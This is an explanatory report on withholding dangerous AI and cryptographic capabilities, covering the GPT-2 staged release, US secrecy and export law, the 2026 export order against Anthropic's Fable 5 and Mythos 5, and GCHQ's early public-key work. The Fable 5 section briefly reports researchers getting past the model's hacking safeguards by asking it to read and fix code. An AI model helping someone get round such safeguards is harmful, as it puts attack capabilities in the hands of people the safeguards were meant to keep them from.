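# Who Holds Dangerous AI Capabilities When Publication Is Restricted

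## What can be withheld and who can hold it

Scientists and companies sometimes make discoveries that they, or their governments, consider too dangerous to publish. Older examples come from weapons physics and code-breaking. More recently, biologists have argued over whether to publish the details of altered viruses, and AI developers have held back some models for fear of misuse. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, named the general problem an "information hazard", which is a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could harm people or enable someone to harm them.

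A *withheld capability* is a finding, method or AI model that works but that someone deliberately keeps from the public. A *holder* is any person or body that can use it, lawfully or not. Holders can include the discoverers, the people they have told, and anyone who has stolen it or found it separately. Withholding limits the number of holders, and much of the dispute about it is over who they should be and for how long. The *exclusive period* is the time between a discovery and the moment an outsider also has it. It can end through a leak, a theft or *independent rediscovery*, in which a second party finds the same thing without help from the first.

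### Five layers of withholding

A developer that "keeps a model secret" may be withholding any of five things: the fact that a result exists, the result itself, the method behind it, a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or only the right to use the model. What an outsider can still do depends heavily on which of these is withheld.

Someone who does not know that a result exists may stumble on it, but has no reason to look for it until the news is out. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and this was the largest part of the secret. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that scientists who had worked on the bomb argued there was "no secret to be kept", since Soviet physicists could work out the rest. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's scheme, describes two hazards that apply here. An idea hazard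 arises when a general idea creates risk without any detailed specification, and an attention hazard arises when merely drawing attention to something creates risk.

An outsider who knows a result exists, but not what it is, can take general precautions and start searching for it. The public has been in roughly this position since 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed they had found weaknesses in some widely used encryption and restricted access to the findings.

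Publishing a result without its method lets defenders plan, while attackers have to rebuild the method. Google tried this in March 2026. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that a quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most cryptocurrencies with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (its basic hardware units), about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. Google withheld the circuits, which are the sequence of operations the computer would run, and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check the claim without seeing the circuits. Two months later, a researcher in Rennes had matched the circuits by combining ideas from the team's earlier papers, according to *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). Gidney, who had found the underlying improvement, adds that knowing a solution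 exists is sometimes enough to find it, and recalls George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework.

Outsiders who lack a model's weights mostly need money and skill to replace them. If the method is public, an outsider with data and computing power can train a similar model. Weights are also the layer that leaks most completely, because a copied file works as well as the original. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

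A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still decide which customers may use the model. In a *restricted release*, it gives access only to chosen users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 under *Project Glasswing* (2026) with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Everyone else can read about such a model and benefit when its users fix flaws, but to have the capability themselves they must wait, steal the model or build their own.

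Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, divides availability more finely, into eight grades that range from an idea through pseudocode, training data and trained models to a ready-made product. Hagendorff argues that the less detail researchers share, the more expertise a third party needs to reproduce the work. So withholding part of a result usually stops people who lack the skill or budget to recreate what is missing, but it seldom stops everyone.

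### Who the holders are

The first holders are the developer's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define *internal deployment* as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The system is in productive use, not just being tested. It is often a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models of its time, and staff may use a version without the refusals and filters that customers encounter. Regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist or what they can do, so the people with the fullest access are also among the hardest for outsiders to observe.

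Security agencies also get involved early, either because they have a legal claim or because discoverers go to them. Google consulted the US government before its March announcement, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported their encryption findings to the government. A government can then apply *classification*, which legally marks information as secret and limits access to cleared people who need it.

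Chosen partners are outside organisations to which the developer gives access on agreed terms. They bring expertise that the developer lacks. However, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on its first experiment of this kind, noted that the chance of a premature release through hacks or leaks rises with the number of partners.

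A withholder most wants to exclude rival states and thieves. One legal tool against them is the *export control*, a rule that requires a government licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or share them with foreigners. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country also legally counts as an export, called a *deemed export*. Independent researchers are a more awkward group because they may mean no harm but have signed no agreement. The researcher in Rennes became a holder by reading public papers and was free to publish. The public usually gets the capability last, if at all.

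Four questions help compare arrangements as different as a classified cipher and a restricted AI model: who decides to withhold, who gets access, when the restriction ends, and who can object. An arrangement may address one of these carefully and not address another at all.

### When does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Whether withholding a capability made anyone safer is a separate question from who holds it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for judging whether publishing dangerous research does more to help people who want to misuse it or people who want to prevent misuse. The framework covers only security and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight, so research that fails the security test might still be worth publishing.

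The first step is to assess *counterfactual possession*, meaning whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway. Attackers may discover it independently or get it from one another, and in either case publication adds little. Another laboratory may also publish it first, but Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard that possibility and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, presumably because a field in which everyone cites everyone else's imminent publication would never withhold anything. This is the most debatable part of the framework. A laboratory that holds back alone gives up the benefits of publishing and may improve safety very little, and Solaiman and colleagues observed from experience that the effect of one publication decision often depends on other people's.

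The next factor is the capacity to absorb and apply research. Attackers have to notice a paper and understand it, and they need whatever it leaves out, which may be a lot of equipment and know-how. Knowledge that is useful to one side can also help the other. For example, people can learn how to evade a detector from its design.

The third and fourth steps are to establish whether defenders have an effective defence and how hard it is to spread. A website's owner can repair a flaw in one place, but other remedies require millions of people to replace hardware or change their habits. The first step also applies to defenders, because publication does little for them if they already knew of the danger or would soon have found it.

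From the first two steps, Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the actors who gain most from publication are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. They call this the "Goldilocks zone". If *a* is the chance that an actor could use the knowledge once it was public, and *d* is the chance that the same actor would have discovered it alone, the gain from publication is *a* − *d*. With invented numbers, a novice with *a* = 0.05 and *d* = 0 gains 0.05, a leading state laboratory with *a* = 1 and *d* = 0.9 gains 0.1, and a competent criminal group with *a* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1 gains 0.6.

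The zone depends on the kind of knowledge. If only a handful of people could have had the original insight, *d* is close to zero for nearly everyone, and the zone extends up to include the most capable actors. Ready-to-run attack code extends it down to amateurs. The parts of a single AI publication therefore help different people. The insight matters most to strong research teams, the code to weaker ones, and the weights to those who cannot pay for training. This is a good reason to treat the layers of withholding separately.

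This analysis favours disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws without help. The exception is the period before a repair exists, when the flaw is a *zero-day*, meaning that the people who could repair it don't know about it or that attackers are already exploiting it. Security researchers therefore usually warn the vendor before publishing.

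Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks in each building. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. A centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help anyone design a bunker. *Gain-of-function research*, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily between mammals, raises the same problem when no vaccine is in prospect.

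Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much of AI is closer to these cases than to software. AI systems imitate things people do, so their misuse tends to exploit social habits, which a software update can't fix. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody wants to give up. Automatic detection is of limited help, because attackers can train their systems against the detector and because screening calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. The likeliest defenders, large technology companies, also employ researchers who could well make the discovery without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

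That conclusion fits the AI of 2019 better than it fits later models. When a model's dangerous skill is finding software flaws, the flaws can be fixed in software, so some of the old case for disclosure applies again. Flaws in the mathematics of encryption are harder to fix. The remedy for the weaknesses found in 2026 is *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect their own move to it to continue into the first half of 2027.

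### GPT-2: a staged release in 2019

Shevlane and Dafoe were considering the case of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It published a technical paper and a much smaller version but withheld the dataset, the training code and the large model's weights, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It released the rest in stages over nine months.

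| 2019 | Released to the public | Shared with partners only |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124-million-parameter model, paper | |
| May | 355-million model, sample outputs from all sizes | 774-million and 1.5-billion models |
| August | 774-million model | 1.5-billion model |
| November | 1.5-billion model | |

Many capable actors could have built GPT-2 even if OpenAI withheld it. OpenAI acknowledged in its February announcement that some researchers could reproduce the work, and claimed only that withholding the model would limit their number at first and give the field time for discussion. By August, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to release a full-size version on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. Leahy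 withheld it after discussions with other researchers.

Two master's students at Brown University did publish their replica of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how the pair, who had no experience in language modelling, adapted the public code of a similar model named Grover and rebuilt the training data by following links from Reddit. They had to guess at OpenAI's filtering rules and could not reach its researchers. Training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided, and the result performed much like the original on most of the standard tests. The two argued that if they could do this, many others could too, and that defenders needed such models to detect synthetic text. Their replica of the dataset stayed in use after the dispute, with close to 500,000 downloads a month according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset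 created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

The threat from GPT-2 depended mainly on who had the ability to apply it. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding and no sign of building anything. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into three tiers (curious novices, moderately skilled programmers and state-backed groups) and judged that staged release would mainly affect the low and middle tiers. This is close to the Goldilocks zone, because somebody who could run a downloaded model but could not find $50,000 to train one had to wait. States did not have to wait, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

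Defences improved little in the meantime. OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of synthetic text would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. Its own detector, described in November in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. OpenAI released the model anyway. Readers in a Cornell survey had found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence, since the actors most able to misuse the model were also the best at hiding. It could also mean either that the delay protected people or that the model was never very dangerous.

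OpenAI answered nearly all of the four questions by itself. It decided to withhold the model, gave access to four research institutions, at Cornell, Middlebury, Oregon and Texas, and chose the end date. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to show OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and could not publish without its written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. Outsiders had no formal way to object. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI's release strategy could have been much better, whether or not the decision to withhold was correct. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose early users, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report. In practice, the effective way to object was to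 replicate the model, which kept getting cheaper. By May 2024, anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

In 2019 OpenAI held back an entire model because it might write convincing fake news. In September 2026 the company planned to release its far stronger Astra model broadly and reserve only the most powerful hacking capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

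## Legal controls on publication and export

OpenAI could decide on its own whether to publish GPT-2 because no law required it to release the model or keep it secret. For some other kinds of knowledge, governments make that decision. Ordinary classification in the United States covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it mostly binds officials and contractors. The Atomic Energy Act, secrecy orders on patent applications, and export controls also apply to people who have never worked for the government. In June 2026 the government applied export controls to two AI models, one of which was already on public sale.

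### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created the category of *restricted data*. It covers all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The government reads the Act as covering even a weapon design that a private person works out from public textbooks. Officials have rarely applied the Act to private work, but in 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a laser process for enriching uranium that Silex, an Australian company, had developed privately.

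Congress decided in advance to withhold a whole subject, and the Department of Energy decides which parts to release. Only people who have a security clearance and need the data may see it. Restricted data has no expiry date, whereas most other classified documents are declassified after 25 years unless an agency finds a reason to keep them secret. A person who wants to publish can ask the department to declassify the material. Anyone who publishes without permission risks prison, for life in the worst cases, and the Attorney General can ask a judge to block publication beforehand.

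In 1979 the US Attorney General sued to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance journalist Howard Morland, had no access to classified papers and relied on encyclopedias, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He hoped to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear arms. Before the suit, the magazine had asked the Department of Energy to check the article. Officials replied that it contained restricted data and offered to rewrite it, but the editors refused.

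Judge Robert Warren blocked the article on 9 March 1979 and issued a longer injunction on 26 March. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, since that takes a large industrial base, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and develop a bomb faster. Such a country would be in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, though it is a state rather than a criminal group. Warren reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's freedom of speech, but that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

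During the appeal, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with details of hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The laboratory had declassified the report by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the design in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

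The injunction delayed the article by about six months. It also created an attention hazard, because the government could only win by telling a court that Morland's article contained real secrets, which confirmed that a journalist's guesses were broadly right. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb, though a country that had used it would be unlikely to say so. The appeal ended without a decision, so no higher court has ruled on whether the government may forbid private citizens to publish ideas they worked out independently.

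### Secrecy orders on patents

The US Patent and Trademark Office normally publishes patent applications after 18 months. It first screens them for military significance and shows the relevant ones to defence agencies. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of an interested agency, rather than the patent office, decides whether publication would harm national security. If so, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold both the publication and the patent for as long as national security requires, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

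*Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a patent attorney's talk from February 2026, gives the latest count of secrecy orders in force as 6,543. This is consistent with the official series in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which rises from 5,915 orders at the end of fiscal year 2020 to 6,471 at the end of 2024. New orders grew much faster, from 45 in 2020 to 356 in 2024, of which the Navy and Air Force sponsored 281.

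These orders vary in strictness. Of the new orders in 2024, 145 were of the mildest type, which is meant to prevent unlawful exports but lets the inventor share the technology with Americans for business purposes. Another 94 covered classified material, and 102 were general orders, which forbid the inventor to tell anyone without the Commissioner's consent. In each case, both the inventor and the sponsoring agency hold the invention, and the government may use it but may have to pay.

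Most orders cover inventions the government helped fund. The contentious ones are "John Doe" orders, which restrict private inventors who have no government contract. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 43 of them among the 85 new orders in fiscal 2018 and considered them constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private citizen's speech in advance. Hansen counted only 18 new John Doe orders in fiscal 2025. The agencies have not released their criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether the inventions are dangerous.

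A secrecy order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor can petition for its removal and then appeal, but officials, not a judge, decide both. Disclosing the invention carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. An inventor can claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, but as Hansen points out, it is hard to prove what an invention would have earned if the order kept it off the market.

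Secrecy orders bind the applicant and anyone else who knows about the order, but someone unaware of it who makes the same discovery is free to publish. The orders also miss inventors who never apply for a patent. The Patent Office has nothing to screen when an AI developer keeps its training methods as trade secrets and its weights on its own servers.

### Export controls and the exemption for published knowledge

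Export controls apply when knowledge moves from one holder to another. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department has separate rules for weapons. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user.

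The deemed-export rule applies these controls within the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip-making plans to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law treats the plans as exported to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, whom the regulations treat like citizens. In a laboratory with an international staff, two colleagues may therefore need different permissions to read the same file.

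The regulations do not cover published technology or software. Technology or software counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread, for example in a journal, in a library or on an open website. The regulations also exempt fundamental research, which they define as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A scientist who plans to publish may discuss such work with foreign colleagues before the paper appears.

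As a result, publishing information can remove it from export control. A laboratory that finds something on the control list and considers it too dangerous to publish may need a licence to warn one trusted expert in another country. It would need no licence to post the finding online for everyone, including the people it fears. Researchers can also lose the fundamental research exemption by agreeing to keep a result secret. The law therefore makes selective sharing harder than full disclosure, even though selective sharing might be safer.

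There are still good reasons for the exemption. The government cannot usefully license information that any foreigner can read in a library, and requiring scientists to get permission before publishing would in effect be censorship. In 1985 President Reagan signed a directive that made classification the proper way to control sensitive federally funded research and left the rest open as far as possible. But governments have made exceptions. The Commerce Department keeps some control over published encryption software and over files that let a machine make a gun, and the Dutch government once required a virologist to get an export licence before sending a bird flu paper to a journal.

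Encryption software also led to the main court fight over whether publishing can count as exporting. In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition. It allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export a book containing the source code of several ciphers, but not the same code on a disk. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program named Snuffle, learned that this would require an arms export licence, and sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a binding appellate ruling.

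The Bureau of Industry and Security decides what to control, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy help review licence applications. Knowledge stops being controlled when the Bureau removes it from its control list or somebody publishes it. The Bureau's decisions are hard to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the statute people usually use to sue federal agencies. Challengers mostly have to argue that the Bureau exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

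### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

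*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence to export something it could previously export freely. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the Bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and that they take effect without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally involves.

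#### The security concern

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on the same model, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept the wider public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past those safeguards, and the government learned of it. An administration official explained the decision in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. They wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which the official thought might take a few weeks. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

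Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

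In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this is an argument about counterfactual possession: withdrawing Fable 5 protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from models already on sale. It answers the Amazon report well, but it is weaker against the wider worry that someone would find a more powerful bypass, since Anthropic itself expected testers eventually to find a "universal" one that would unlock many dangerous skills at once. A short delay while defenders prepare is also the usual practice with zero-days. But the government never published its evidence, and by Anthropic's account the letter gave no details of the concern. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. That is hard to explain if the reason was purely technical, and the Defense Department was already in a separate feud with Anthropic.

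#### Whether access to a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to restrict all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons.

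Treating the model as controlled technology was also new. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the plans for a missile part, and Lutnick's letter identified no item for which Fable 5 was required. The Biden administration had issued a narrower rule on model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it. Even that rule exempted models whose developers had published the weights because, as *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) observes, nobody can contain a file after its release. The exemption for published knowledge thus carried over to AI, and a developer could have avoided the rule by publishing its model's weights.

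The boldest step was to treat remote use as an export. A Fable 5 customer sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had told companies that letting foreigners use software this way was not an export. The House of Representatives evidently also thought that existing export controls did not cover remote access, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them.

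Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for the government, which is that access might gradually give away the technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this possibility should not make a conversation an export, because the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

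Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible. Some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology, and foreign customers receive the model's answers. On this theory, a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if the safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disputed whether they could. Rozenshtein also warned that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

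#### Objections, exemptions and withdrawal

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evidence and the department's criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act prescribes for emerging technologies.

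One customer, a San Jose company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government over the shutdown on 23 June. It employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada, and it told the court that the shutdown threatened its existence. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) adds that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the systems it was evaluating.

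The government began to ease its restrictions on 26 June, after two weeks of talks. In a second letter, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Restrictions remained on Fable 5, the version made for the public, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5.

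Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the withdrawal letter cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

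| Who could use the models in June and July 2026 | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Both | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |
| US customers | Fable 5 | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |
| Allies | Fable 5; UK institute had test access | Neither | Neither | Fable 5; wider access to Mythos 5 under discussion |
| Trusted US partners | Fable 5; a small number had Mythos 5 | Neither | Mythos 5, if on the approved list | Fable 5; Mythos 5 if on the approved list |
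| US federal agencies | Test access | Government testing only | Mythos 5, if on the approved list | Fable 5; Mythos 5 if on the approved list |

The order did not name Mythos Preview, the earlier model that Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations since April, and Techzine described initial confusion among these partners over whether it was covered. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which relays a Bloomberg report, found that some partners kept the model throughout the first days of the shutdown. Two of them, the network company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed this. Techzine also reported that at least some participants had retained access, but neither article establishes that all 200 did. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been due to join them but learned that it would not get access. Anthropic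 was therefore still deciding who held this model, and it did not explain how it chose.

Legion dropped the lawsuit once access returned, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled. Morland, Bernstein and Legion all challenged a control that the government then lifted or relaxed, and none of the challenges produced a binding appellate decision on whether the control had been lawful. Each change helped the people affected, but the government could still rely on its legal theory in later cases.

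Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that letters of this kind do not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets (S&P Global, 2026). He added that AI companies now knew the Bureau had tools to use if they did not follow the voluntary process that President Trump had created by executive order on 2 June for testing new models. Developers may therefore give the government a say over a release without being ordered to. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June at officials' request. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

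### China's draft controls of October 2026

Draft export controls that China's commerce ministry published in October 2026 would require a company to get permission before deploying a restricted model overseas, but would let foreigners keep using it over the internet. Lutnick's order had restricted that kind of remote use. A customer in Brazil could put questions to a restricted model running in China, but the developer would need a licence to install the model in a Brazilian data centre. The weights, and the power to cut off access, would stay in China.

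The ministry would decide what to restrict and which exports to license. It said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

Under the Chinese draft, technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, much as it is in the United States. Foreign users who have downloaded a Chinese model's weights would keep them. But the draft also provides simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a Chinese developer might need the state's permission before first releasing a restricted model's weights. An American developer, by contrast, can usually take knowledge out of export control by publishing it.

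## Classified cryptography: discoveries the state kept for itself

Code-breaking agencies seldom need legal controls on publication to keep their own discoveries secret, because their mathematicians work under classification from the start and outsiders don't know there is anything to ask for. Britain's GCHQ and the US National Security Agency (NSA) both read foreign communications and protect their own governments' messages, so a new method in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, can help with one of these jobs and make the other harder.

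### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, the number that sets the cipher. Armed forces had to deliver huge quantities of keys to their units in advance. James Ellis of GCHQ assumed, like everyone else, that this was unavoidable, because without a shared secret an eavesdropper would know as much as the intended recipient. He recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after finding a proposal in a wartime Bell Telephone report. The recipient of a telephone call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, which nobody else could do. The caller needed no key, because the recipient took part in the encryption.

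*Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* explains public-key cryptography with padlocks. Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office and keeps the only key. Anyone can lock a box for him, but only he can open it. In the mathematical version, the padlock is a *public key* that Bob can print in a directory, and he keeps the matching private key secret.

In January 1970 Ellis used imaginary look-up tables, far too large to build, to prove that such a system could exist. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, and the sender uses the product to scramble a message that only someone who knows the two primes can unscramble. For example, the recipient picks 3 and 5 and publishes 15. To send the message 2, the sender raises 2 to the 15th power, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, 8. The recipient cubes 8 and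 divides by 5, which leaves 2, then divides 8 by 3, which also leaves 2. The only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and by 3 is 2, the original message. Factoring 15 is easy, but factoring the product of two primes hundreds of digits long is extremely hard.

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, added a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Each picks a secret number, raises a public number to that power, divides by a large public number and sends the remainder. Each then repeats the calculation on the number they receive, using the same secret power, and both get the same result. In an earlier GCHQ paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson conceded that the security of such a scheme depended on nobody discovering a good algorithm for the eavesdropper's problem.

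Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea in 1976 and, in November of that year, the key agreement method that Williamson had already found. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, described RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. None of them knew of the British work. GCHQ had been ahead by more than six years on the general idea and by three years and four months on Cocks's method, the most important one. It said nothing publicly until December 1997, when it released the history that Ellis had written ten years earlier. Ellis had died a few days before the release (Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*).

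GCHQ first released the papers as retyped copies, and one security researcher wondered whether it had altered them. In 2016 it published scans of James Ellis's original work, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. A contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange compared scans with the retyped versions and found only trivial differences, so GCHQ's claim to have discovered public key cryptography first looks sound.

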